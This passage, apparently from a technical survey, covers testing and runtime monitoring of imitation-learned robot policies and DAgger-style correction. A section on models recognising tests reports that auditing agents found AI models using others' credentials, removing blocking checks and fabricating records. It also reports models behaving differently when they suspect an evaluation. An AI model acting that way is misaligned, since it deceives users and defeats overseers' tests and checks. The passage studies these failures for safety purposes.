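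When researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing and told a robot to pick it up, the robot closed its gripper on the empty air where the bottle usually stood. When a can of soup stood there instead, it picked up the soup. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". The robot seems to have memorised a path, and ordinary LIBERO scores don't show whether a robot has done this or can find the bottle.

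In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made seven kinds of change to the same tasks, one at a time, and tested ten models. The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the models. UniVLA is another vision-language-action model.

| Change | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 95.2 | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Background | 25.3 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 92.4 |
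| Lighting | 4.4 | 59.1 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 71.8 | 61.0 | 81.5 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 25.3 | 79.4 | 76.7 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 34.3 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 4.3 | 15.8 | 59.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 50.3 | 6.6 | 37.2 |

UniVLA and π0 score a point apart in the unchanged scenes but have quite different weaknesses. Some of the differences between models come from hardware. OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist, and the success rate of a version without it fell to 16.8% when the main camera moved. The wrist camera also explains much of the tolerance for changes in lighting. With the main camera blacked out, models with a wrist camera still completed roughly 43% to 67% of their tasks.

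OpenVLA-OFT was largely taking its task from the scene, as in Fang and colleagues' tests. It lost only 15.6 points when the researchers rewrote its instructions, but that small drop isn't good evidence that it understood them. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. A tester therefore needs changes that should alter the robot's behaviour as well as changes that shouldn't. With only the second kind, a policy can score well by ignoring its input.

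Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since improved a lot. The policy described in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded 98.2% of the time on the original tasks and 87.8% on the altered ones, where π0.5 scored about two points lower. The policy reached 96.2% when the robot started in a different pose, the change that had been hardest for OpenVLA-OFT a year earlier. It still struggled most with changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the objects.

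*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 93,800 simulated runs with 22 disturbances, each at three strengths. The disturbances included faults in the robot's sense of its own position and delays in carrying out commands. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of runs without disturbances and 40% to 63% of runs with them. π0.5 did best in both conditions, falling from 97.0% to 62.7%, but some lower-ranked models changed places. AVA-VLA was one percentage point ahead of CogACT without disturbances and almost nine points behind it with them.

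Average scores also hide collapses under particular disturbances. Under mild motion blur, π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success rate, but under strong blur it kept 0.5%. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds of its normal success rate under three kinds of language disturbance, but only 0.4% when the instruction contained distracting content. It can apparently succeed without an instruction in some scenes and still fail when the text contains something unexpected, so it doesn't simply ignore text.

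π0.5 scores about 86% on LIBERO-Plus and 63% on LIBERO-MOR, so neither number is a general measure of robustness. Each depends on the list of changes, and on how severe they are. A robot maker could also train on the listed changes until the score was excellent, without learning much about the ones nobody listed.

These tests show which of the listed changes the agent handles badly. They also reveal a wrong cue or wrong aim if one of those changes happens to expose it. They will miss a fault with a specific trigger unless that trigger is on the list.

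Lengthening the list requires many more runs, especially if changes can combine. The 22 disturbances form 231 pairs, which makes 2,079 combinations if each disturbance has three strengths. At 200 runs per combination, the number Chen and colleagues used for single disturbances, a tester would need about 416,000 runs. Even the 93,800 runs they did would take a real robot more than four months of nonstop work at two minutes per run.

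### Searching for failures without running the robot

One answer is to predict which changes will do harm and spend the robot's time on those. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a method that does this for policies that act on camera images. Red teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses as an opponent would.

First, the testers list possible changes, such as a person standing near the table. An image-editing model applies each change to about 100 pictures that the robot's cameras took at the start of normal runs. It makes four versions of every edit, and a second model picks the most faithful or rejects them all.

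The next step measures how unfamiliar each edited picture is to the policy. Write φ(o) for the list of numbers by which the policy's network internally represents a picture o. The method finds the k normal pictures whose representations are closest to φ(o) and averages the distances:

$$s(o)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[1-\cos(\phi(o),\phi(o_i))\big].$$

The score is 0 if the network represents the picture just as it represents its neighbours, and grows as the representations diverge.

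Finally, the method needs a threshold above which a picture counts as abnormal. It sets this threshold by conformal calibration, which uses past cases to find a value that new cases of the same kind will exceed no more often than a chosen rate. Here that rate is the policy's failure rate in normal runs. The policies in the experiment succeeded in about 65% of normal runs, so the threshold is set so that about 35% of normal pictures exceed it. The predicted success rate under a change is the share of edited pictures that stay below the threshold. For example, if 90 of 100 pictures of a higher table exceeded it, the predicted success rate would be 10%.

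That last step assumes, without proof, that a policy fails about as often as its first view looks abnormal. The researchers checked this with more than 500 runs on a real robot arm, covering twelve changes and two policies. On average, the predictions were off by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the changes was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second.

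Majumdar and colleagues say that chance would produce errors of roughly this size, since they measured each success rate from only about 20 runs. That explanation is reasonable for the first policy. With 20 runs, chance alone would put a measured rate off by about 9 points on average if the true rate were 50%, and by less at other rates. For the second policy, a good part of the error must come from the predictions themselves.

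Still, the method found that raising or lowering the table cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. People could easily have guessed the opposite, because the training data contained more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in varied positions.

The predictions also helped improve the policy. The researchers recorded about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance: blue light, a different table height and a blue background. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions. It also succeeded two to five times as often under other colours of light and background for which they had recorded no new demonstrations.

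The method can't detect a change that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object that looks the same. When it edits the lighting, the shadows don't move, and its edits to the overhead and wrist images may be inconsistent. Because it uses only the start of a run, it will probably also miss a policy that begins in a familiar position and then drifts away from it. It is poorly suited to detecting a wrong goal because it measures only unfamiliarity. For example, the first view of the agent that followed an unreliable partner may have looked familiar.

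Developers can use other agents to search for bad behaviour in language-model agents. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power for this. The auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user.

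A search of this kind can show that a failure exists, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because the searcher picks cases that look likely to fail. For the same reason, the 3/n limit doesn't apply when a search finds nothing, since its n cases aren't a random sample. An empty search is more reassuring when the searcher is good at finding faults, which testers can check by planting some and counting how many it finds.

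### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that an agent acts the same way in a test as in use. This seems safe for a policy that only steers by camera images, but it is much less safe for large language models, whose training data includes a great deal of text about how people test AI. These models begin by imitating human text, and developers then train them by reinforcement, which may teach them to take account of how a task will be graded. Their behaviour in tests is therefore not direct evidence about agents trained by imitation alone.

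The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that help overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening. According to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), in 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

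This could greatly weaken the statistics. Suppose a model completes 300 runs of such a test without a failure, but raises the possibility that it is being tested in 96% of them. If only the other 12 runs show how it would act in real use, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 22%, not 1%. This is pessimistic, since a model can wonder whether it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway. But the 12 runs may not be reliable evidence either. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's own risk report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

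Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test runs and 5% to 24% of the real cases.

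A model's success seemed to depend on what it thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed that they should respect warnings succeeded 61% of the time. Those that took the warnings for malicious instructions planted to mislead them, and thought the test was about resisting these, succeeded 23% of the time. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were being tested, it made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, so the size of the gap is less certain than the effect of naming a purpose, which was measured in an experiment.

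A weaker cue may be enough to change a newer model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post based on a few days' work, describes a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one sentence, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut the cheating of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The added sentence hints at what the benchmark measures, so this finding doesn't clearly conflict with the OpenAI result. But it shows that a low rate of cheating in a recognisable test can be a poor guide to the rate elsewhere.

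More realistic tests help, but they go out of date. Infobae reports that OpenAI says its models recognize tests more with each generation, and that a setting which seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Even simulations built from real conversations can be recognizable as tests if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. OpenAI has started to directly track the gap between tests and real use, which requires records of how the model behaves after deployment.

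## Warning signs while the imitator runs

An imitator will eventually meet a situation that its tests didn't cover, however many there were. A monitor running alongside it could still prevent harm, but only if something the monitor measures changes before the harmful act. Continual learning can prevent harm only under the same condition.

Robot monitors mostly check for three signs. The first is an unfamiliar observation, meaning an input unlike those in the demonstrations or in earlier successful runs, such as a snow-covered road for a car whose recordings all come from summer. The second is action uncertainty, which appears in the policy's output as probability spread over many different manoeuvres or a plan that changes sharply from one moment to the next. The third is lack of progress, which becomes visible only over time, for example when a car is still waiting a minute after the light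 turned green.

These signs don't always occur together. The car that repeats its last action would show only a lack of progress. Its training recordings include frames where the light has just turned green and the driver is still braking, so the view is familiar and the policy brakes with complete confidence.

### How FIPER combines two signs

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and actions are uncertain at the same time. FIPER needs no examples of failure. It works with policies that generate actions partly at random, so the same observation can lead to different plans.

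To score unfamiliar observations, FIPER uses random network distillation. The engineers create a network g with random parameters and never train it. They then train a second network f to reproduce g's outputs on observations from successful runs. On similar observations f keeps matching g, but on unfamiliar ones the two tend to diverge. The score for an observation o is the distance between their outputs:

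$$s(o)=\lVert f(o)-g(o)\rVert.$$

Both networks receive the observation after the policy's own image encoder has processed it. This makes the score more sensitive to differences that affect the policy, but a change in the observation that doesn't change the encoder's output can't raise the score.

FIPER scores action uncertainty by sampling many sequences of future actions from the policy for the same observation. For each future step, it sorts the sampled actions into bins and computes their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of samples in a bin. It then sums the entropies over all steps. Suppose half the sampled sequences pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left and half pass it 10 cm to the right. The variance is large, but the samples fill only two bins, so the entropy is log 2, or 0.69. If the samples were instead spread evenly over eight bins between those two positions, the robot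 would be more likely to hit the obstacle, and the entropy would rise to log 8, or 2.08, even though the variance would be smaller.

FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, because a policy can often succeed despite one strange image. When the researchers used only the current step, the monitor flagged most successful runs. When they added up scores from the whole run, alarms came very late, mainly because failed runs last longer and so build up higher totals.

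FIPER raises an alarm when both scores exceed their thresholds. It sets the thresholds from successful runs, using 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each task on a real robot. In the version that performed best, the threshold at each moment is a high percentile of the successful runs' scores at that moment.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER in five environments, altering some runs to provoke failures. The simulated tasks were sorting blocks into boxes, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place. Real robots folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair. FIPER caught 91% of the failures but also flagged 35% of the successful runs. Averaging the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone gives a balanced accuracy of 78%, where guessing would give 50%. Balanced accuracy ranged from 66% for sorting to 96% for pushing the chair. The researchers chose the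 window lengths and threshold type that did best across these same environments, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

On average, the alarm came after 30% of the time allowed for the task, counted from the start of the run. That figure doesn't show how long before the failure the alarm came, or whether anyone could still have prevented the failure.

A false-alarm rate of 35% would be disruptive in ordinary use. If a robot fails in 10 of every 1,000 tasks, FIPER at these rates would catch about 9 of the failures and interrupt about 347 of the 990 successes, so only one alarm in 39 would be real. The false-alarm rate might be lower in everyday conditions, since these tests included deliberate changes. Requiring both signs already reduces false alarms a lot. When either sign alone could trigger the alarm, the monitor caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successes.

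### Monitors for density, consistency and progress

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which can use any of several scores to detect failures. The best, a density score, measures only how unfamiliar the observations are. A network learns to turn observations from successful runs into standard random noise centred on zero. Unfamiliar observations tend to end up far from zero, and the squared distance is the score. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% across four simulated tasks and 74% across two tasks on a real two-armed robot. Those averages take the best score in each setting, so an engineer who had to choose one in advance would do worse. When Römer and colleagues ran the density score on their own tasks, its balanced accuracy was 69%.

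*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes Sentinel, which runs two monitors in parallel. One detects erratic behaviour. Robot policies often plan several steps ahead and replan before finishing those steps, so successive sets of plans overlap. The monitor compares the overlapping parts and adds up the differences over the run. If the robot plans to go left round an obstacle, then right, then left again, the total rises quickly.

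The other monitor is a vision-language model that classifies the run as normal or failing, based on the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It catches robots that stall, drift away or smoothly put an object in the wrong place. On runs that mostly failed in these ways, the consistency monitor alone caught only 44% of failures, while the two together caught 93%. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and wrongly flagged one of 10 successes.

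The progress monitor is slow. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. The thesis treats this delay as acceptable because failures to make progress don't need an urgent response. That is reasonable when a robot has stalled, but less so when it is confidently doing something harmful, such as putting a hot pan on a plastic tray.

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) also looks for inconsistency, but responds by returning the robot to an earlier position. It computes the mean squared difference between the robot's new plan and its plan from one step before, for the same future moments. Over six tasks on a real two-armed robot, this caught 92% of failures and flagged 2% of successes. It did worst at folding a towel, where it missed half the failures. Cloth moves unpredictably, so the robot's plans keep changing even when the task is going well.

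Before deployment, Rewind-IL uses a vision-language model to pick out safe moments in the demonstration videos, such as just after the robot has grasped an object. After an alarm, the arms return to the most recent of these safe positions that the robot has passed, and the policy starts again with a blank plan. In one test, a person disturbed every run until part of the task visibly failed. The success rate was 18.3% without Rewind-IL and 76.7% with it. Replacing the detector with a version of FAIL-Detect lowered the success rate to 67.5%. Keeping the detector but returning only to where the warning score had cleared lowered it to 20.8%, because the robot was still on the path that had led to the failure.

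A late alarm can therefore be useful if the robot can try again. But moving the arms back doesn't undo changes to the scene, such as a spilled drink. Zheng and colleagues don't check the state of the scene before a retry, which they leave to future work.

### How late the alarms come

An alarm must come earlier to prevent harm than to let the robot retry a task. Xu and colleagues found that their score often jumped just as an object slipped from the gripper, which made the alarms easy to interpret but too late to prevent the drop. According to the thesis, Sentinel also detects failures as they occur and is not meant to predict them.

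Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, measured how long after the start of each failure their monitor raised an alarm. The monitor learns from successful demonstrations how the camera image should change over a few frames, given the robot's commands, and raises an alarm when the actual change is improbable. In four tasks resembling parts of surgery, with a camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 95.6% of 320 failed runs and wrongly flagged 2.5% of 80 successful ones. With a fixed camera, it caught only 46.2% of failed runs.

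The wrist-camera alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after onset. The delay was 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the lens and 3.44 seconds when a needle started in an unusual position. The researchers counted only alarms after onset as detections, so the average leaves out any earlier warnings. A one-second delay is short enough to stop a robot that has dropped a needle, but it may be too long if the robot is cutting in the wrong place.

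| Monitor and test | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, five tasks | 91% | 35% | 30% of the time limit |
| FIPER with a conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% of the time limit |
| Sentinel, pushing a real chair | 100% | 10% | 9.6 seconds after the start |
| Rewind-IL, six two-armed tasks | 92% | 2% | Not reported |
| Surgical monitor, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% | 0.98 seconds after onset |

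These rows can't be used to rank the monitors, because the tasks and failures differ. Zheng's team and Huang's team both tested a version of FIPER's unfamiliarity score. It caught 91% of failures and flagged 41% of successes in Zheng's tests, but caught 42% of failures and flagged 2.5% of successes in Huang's.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Huang and colleagues' threshold shows how conformal calibration works. They recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the largest of the 19. Now suppose the robot completes another successful run under the same conditions. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the old ones, its peak is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, so the chance that it is the highest, and sets off a false alarm, is 1 in 20. In general, with N successful runs and a target rate α, the threshold is the peak with rank

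$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

counting from the lowest. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed. It only requires that the runs be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

The number of calibration runs limits how low a false-alarm rate can be guaranteed. With 10 runs, even a threshold set at the highest peak guarantees only a rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%. The guarantee also has to cover the whole run, but FIPER's best-performing threshold controls the rate at each moment separately. If 5% of successful runs exceeded such a threshold at each of 20 independent moments, 64% would exceed it at least once. Römer and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover this threshold. It does cover the conformal band, which flagged fewer successful runs but also caught fewer failures.

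Zheng and colleagues calibrated the alarm threshold on single frames, so that about one frame in 1,000 from successful runs would exceed it. At 30 frames per second, that allows one such frame every 33 seconds. Only 2% of successful runs set off the alarm in their tests, but the calibration didn't guarantee a rate that low. Allowing 5% of frames to exceed the threshold cut average balanced accuracy from 95% to 51%, little better than guessing.

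Even a correct guarantee on the false-alarm rate doesn't limit missed failures, since an alarm that never sounds would satisfy it. To bound the misses in the same way, engineers would need a representative sample of failures, which they lack when the failures are hidden.

The guarantee is also weakest in unfamiliar conditions, where the monitor is most needed. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that it applies only to successful runs in familiar conditions. In a new kitchen with dimmer lighting, for example, even successful runs may score higher than every calibration run, so an alarm shows that something has changed but no longer suggests that the robot will fail. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists less dramatic changes that also keep the guarantee from strictly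 holding in deployment, including hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the operator's behaviour.

Continual learning adds another source of change, because each update alters the policy and so may alter its scores on successful runs. The engineers then have to collect new calibration runs or accept an unknown false-alarm rate.

In practice, thresholds sometimes transfer well. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that scores on successful runs looked similar for tasks that were in the calibration data and tasks that were not. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) instead trained and calibrated the detector on runs they had deliberately altered by adding clutter and rewording instructions. On a real robot running π0, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. The improved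 detector was still far from dependable in this test. Calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, although that rule benefits from more than half the runs having failed, and the detector's scores are averages over many alarm settings.

### Harmless novelty

Xu and colleagues gave a green towel to a robot that had trained to wipe up spills with only white and grey ones. It usually failed but sometimes succeeded, and a good monitor would not have flagged the successes. With thresholds set in familiar conditions, though, most of the scores they tested flagged too many successful runs on this task and on folding a crumpled towel, and at times flagged nearly all of them. The researchers suggest that some of these runs were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures. They also tried calibrating thresholds in each new setting, but that requires successful runs from a setting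 before the monitor can work there.

Monitors based on the robot's actions can raise fewer false alarms when something is unfamiliar but harmless. In the thesis's box-closing task, the robot succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Monitors that measured how far the images were from familiar ones flagged all of those successful runs, while the action-based consistency monitor flagged 7% of them.

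A robot's observations can look novel just because it stopped suddenly. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a rice-scooping robot's observations were from its training data. In one run, the distance peaked when the spoon missed the bowl and the robot got stuck, but in others it also rose when the robot stopped abruptly and shook the camera. Two policies also had similar distances even though one performed better, moving an average of 49 grams of rice compared with the other's 41.

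*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) reduces false alarms by passing each anomaly to a vision-language model before raising an alarm. The model classifies the anomaly as harmless or a real failure, so the system depends on the model classifying anomalies correctly.

An imitator that asks its demonstrator for help makes an unnecessary query for each harmless novelty. If both the policy and the monitor learn from the answer, the green towel would then be familiar and need not trigger another query.

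### Familiar scenes and confident mistakes

A confidently wrong action in a familiar scene is harder to detect. FIPER can't raise an alarm then, because it requires both an unfamiliar observation and uncertain actions. The robot that picked up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel may have failed this way, since picking up the can was a task in its training data. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which also combines monitoring of the policy's internal features and its actions, reports failures in which both stayed normal for so long that the alarm came late or not at all. A progress monitor given the instruction could detect the robot reaching for the can, but it would have to do so in time, and someone would have to describe the task correctly.

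A frozen camera keeps supplying an image that was normal a moment ago. Huang and colleagues simulated this fault in 10 runs by repeating old frames until the robot failed. With the wrist camera, the tested version of FAIL-Detect's density score caught one of these failures, and the tested version of FIPER's unfamiliarity score caught none. FIPER's entropy score, which used both cameras, also caught none. The monitor that checked how the image changed caught nine, because a still image is improbable while the arm is moving. Huang and colleagues add that a simple check for frozen cameras might suffice, although someone would have to anticipate that fault.

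An ensemble, a set of policies trained separately on the same task, gives another measure of uncertainty. If the policies choose different actions, at least one must be departing from the others, and the monitor can raise an alarm. But suppose policy i chooses

$$a_i=a^*+b+e_i,$$

where a* is the right action, b is an error that all the policies share and e_i is the error of that policy alone. The difference between two policies is

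$$a_i-a_j=e_i-e_j,$$

so the shared error disappears. If every network learns to go by the bowl instead of the cup, they will all reach for the same wrong place. Adding more networks doesn't help unless one of them learns to go by the cup.

In the surgical tests, disagreement among three policies caught 32% of failures. It caught none of the 10 frozen-camera failures and none of the 20 in which the researchers made the robot drift sideways while holding a ring. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of safety when all the policies receive the same misleading input. These faults came from outside the policies, however, so the results don't measure how often networks learn the same wrong cue. Measuring disagreement among Bayesian models is meant to avoid misleading agreement by comparing every sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator.

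### Failures that give no sign

Self-induced shift usually gives a warning sign, because it takes the imitator to states that successful runs seldom include. The sign may come too late, especially when the first unfamiliar observation is of an object already falling. An imitator that relies on a wrong cue may show no sign until it starts the wrong task or misses the object. A progress monitor can help at that point.

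An agent with a wrong aim may show no warning signs even after its actions diverge from the intended ones, because it can act confidently and make steady progress towards the wrong outcome. A progress monitor could have caught the agent that followed its partner through the spheres in the wrong order only if it had been given the right order.

Detection is more complicated when a policy departs from imitation under a condition c that never occurred in training. An ideal detector of unfamiliar observations would flag c. But something new to the policy happens on most days, and c could be as small a change as a new year in the date. A detector that flagged every such change would raise alarms constantly, while a less sensitive one could miss c. After c occurs, the policy may choose its new actions as confidently and consistently as the old ones. The robot monitors described here were tested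 on slips, disturbances, faulty sensors and unfamiliar objects, so their results are not evidence about hidden aims or planted triggers.

If such a policy can do serious harm with a single action, a progress monitor will also be too late, because the harmful action is the first warning sign. No alarm will prompt the imitator to ask for help or the demonstrator to take over before it happens.

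## Learning from the demonstrator during deployment

An alarm is useful only if someone can respond to it. In continual learning, the demonstrator must respond correctly and in time to prevent harm. Most methods for getting these responses descend from DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues published in 2011.

### How DAgger works

DAgger starts from a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations and then repeats a loop.

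1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the demonstrator which action they would have chosen in each of those states.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection.

In early rounds, the engineers can let the demonstrator control some of the steps, because the policy is still so poor that it would otherwise spend its time in states a better policy would never visit. After the last round, they keep the policy that did best in validation.

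Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a floating track. As with the racing policy that Bagnell described, more recorded laps didn't help plain cloning, because the human driver's laps were all similar. DAgger added about one lap of labelled images per round. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. At five steering commands per second, 15 laps take about 50 minutes of driving.

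In another DAgger experiment, a planning program demonstrated how to play Super Mario Bros. A policy cloned from its play often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching one and so never showed what to do when standing right next to it. DAgger's policy also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner's choices in those positions supplied the missing examples.

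### Why the bound improves

Cloning has a quadratic bound because its error is low only in the demonstrator's states. DAgger aims for low error in the imitator's own states, which makes the bound u T ε′ useful. But each new policy reaches new states, so the training data always seem to be one round behind.

Let π_i be the policy in round i, and let L_i(π) be the loss that any policy π would have on the states π_i reached. The loss is at least as large as the rate of disagreement with the demonstrator. A learning method has "no regret" if

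$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\pi)\;+\;\gamma_N,$$

where γ_N shrinks to zero as the number of rounds N grows. The left side averages each policy's loss in its own states. On the right is the loss of the best single policy, chosen with hindsight, on all the states collected. Call that ε_N. At least one of the N policies must do as well as their average, so its error in use is at most ε_N + γ_N. With enough rounds, roughly in proportion to uT, this gives

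$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon_N+O(1).$$

Retraining on all the data collected so far is a no-regret method because each new round makes up a smaller share of the data. Round 2 is half of the data when it is added, and round 20 is a twentieth. The policy therefore changes less with each round, and the states it reaches become more like those the demonstrator has already labelled.

That argument needs several conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, which roughly means that it has one clear minimum that moves only a little when a little data is added. The linear models in the two games meet this condition, but neural networks don't. The demonstrator's share of control must fall towards zero, or the data will come from runs that the imitator would not produce alone. Mistakes must be recoverable, because otherwise u can be as large as T. Some policy must also fit all the collected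 states well. In the earlier 100-step example, an error of 0.001 gave an extra cost of 0.3, but a policy that has to handle recoveries as well as normal driving may only achieve an error of 0.01, which raises the extra cost to 3.

In the simplest analysis with limited data, the number of runs needed grows with T², which is 10,000 for a task of 100 steps. Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would reduce this to about T. The kart needed far fewer runs than either figure would suggest.

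### Help after, during and before an error

In its basic form, DAgger has to let the imitator reach a bad state before the demonstrator labels it. This did no harm in the racing game, where the software put the kart back in the middle of the track after each fall. DAgger's guarantee doesn't rule out harm along the way either. It limits an average over rounds, which a single disastrous round among a thousand good ones barely affects, and it ensures a good policy at the end but not that the earlier policies were safe to run.

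Suppose an imitation-trained car is about to pull out in front of a lorry. Under basic DAgger, the demonstrator labels the recorded frame "brake" afterwards, which may help next time. With an intervention, the demonstrator brakes as the car pulls out, which works if there is still time and room to stop. With a query, the car waits at the junction and asks the demonstrator what to do. Only the query is sure to come before the action, but the car makes a query only if it detects that it might act wrongly.

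A robot's request for help isn't always a query in this strict sense. If the robot sounds an alarm because it has already dropped something, the person who responds is correcting an error.

### A human decides when to take over

DAgger's labels can also be poor when the demonstrator is a person. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain that people rely on feedback from what they are controlling. If someone turns a steering wheel and the car doesn't respond, they can't judge how far to turn. Sharing control doesn't solve this, because when control switches between the person and the policy, the car seems to respond late and people overcorrect, much as pilots can make an aircraft oscillate while trying to steady it.

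In human-gated DAgger, the policy drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. Only the person's actions during these recoveries go into the training data.

The researchers tested the human-gated method on a two-lane road with stationary cars about every 30 metres. Each policy started from 10,000 labelled actions, and each method then collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, the human-gated policy learned faster and more steadily than cloning or basic DAgger, as measured by collisions and road departures. Basic DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy had more control. The researchers suspect that the apparent lag had by then made the person's labels worse.

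Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car. The obstacles existed only in a simulation that the demonstrator could see, and a separate safety driver watched the car throughout. This setup was sensible, but a missed takeover would have had minor consequences, so the trial doesn't show how well takeovers would protect people on a public road. Kelly and colleagues write that the method is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

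### The robot decides when to ask

Human gating requires someone to watch the robot all the time. Robot-gated methods are meant to avoid this by having the robot request the takeover. Zhang and Cho's SafeDAgger (2016) triggers the request with a classifier trained to recognise unsafe situations. In ThriftyDAgger (2021), the robot requests a takeover when a state is unfamiliar or risky, and the method is designed to keep requests within a budget.

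A method that asks the expert for help as early as possible can waste training data. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one policy on the same number of expert actions but varied the step at which the expert took over. The task was to open a drawer and deal with an object lying in an unfamiliar pose. The retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over at once, and 78% when the expert had taken over at step 80. Much of the data from the early takeovers showed the expert opening the drawer, which the policy could already do.

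TimelyDAgger therefore adjusts its alarm threshold γ after each takeover:

$$\gamma_{\text{new}}=\gamma\,e^{-\beta y}.$$

Here β sets the size of the adjustment. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, so y is 1 and the threshold falls. If there is nothing to undo and the policy would have made nearly the same first moves as the expert, y is −1 and the threshold rises. Otherwise the threshold stays the same.

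On 11 simulated tasks with the robot policy π0.5, policies retrained with TimelyDAgger succeeded 70% of the time on average. Policies trained on the same number of actions from complete demonstrations averaged 46%, as did those trained with a rule that imitated human gating by taking over only after a failure. A program acted as the expert, so these results don't include human delay and error. TimelyDAgger also did best when a real robot had to plug in a cable, though the researchers report only selected sequences of 30 trials.

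The best moment for learning is not necessarily the safest one. If a car requests help 100 metres before a hazard, the driver's first few actions will match the policy's because nothing has happened yet, so the rule would make the car request help later next time. This delay is acceptable for a robot that handles drawers, but it may be dangerous in a car.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates the handover between policy and operator in both directions. A monitor compares the robot's observations and planned actions with moments from its training runs. It calls the operator when the match is poor, and returns control to the policy when the policy's plan again resembles a successful one. The operator holds a pair of arms that move with the robot's, so the operator can take over without repositioning them first.

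They compared this with human gating on seven real two-armed tasks, such as folding a towel or packing a lidded box. Each policy began with 30 demonstrations, and each method then ran two rounds of correction.

| Training | Average success | Extra time in control, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 30.9% | None |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Human-gated corrections | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
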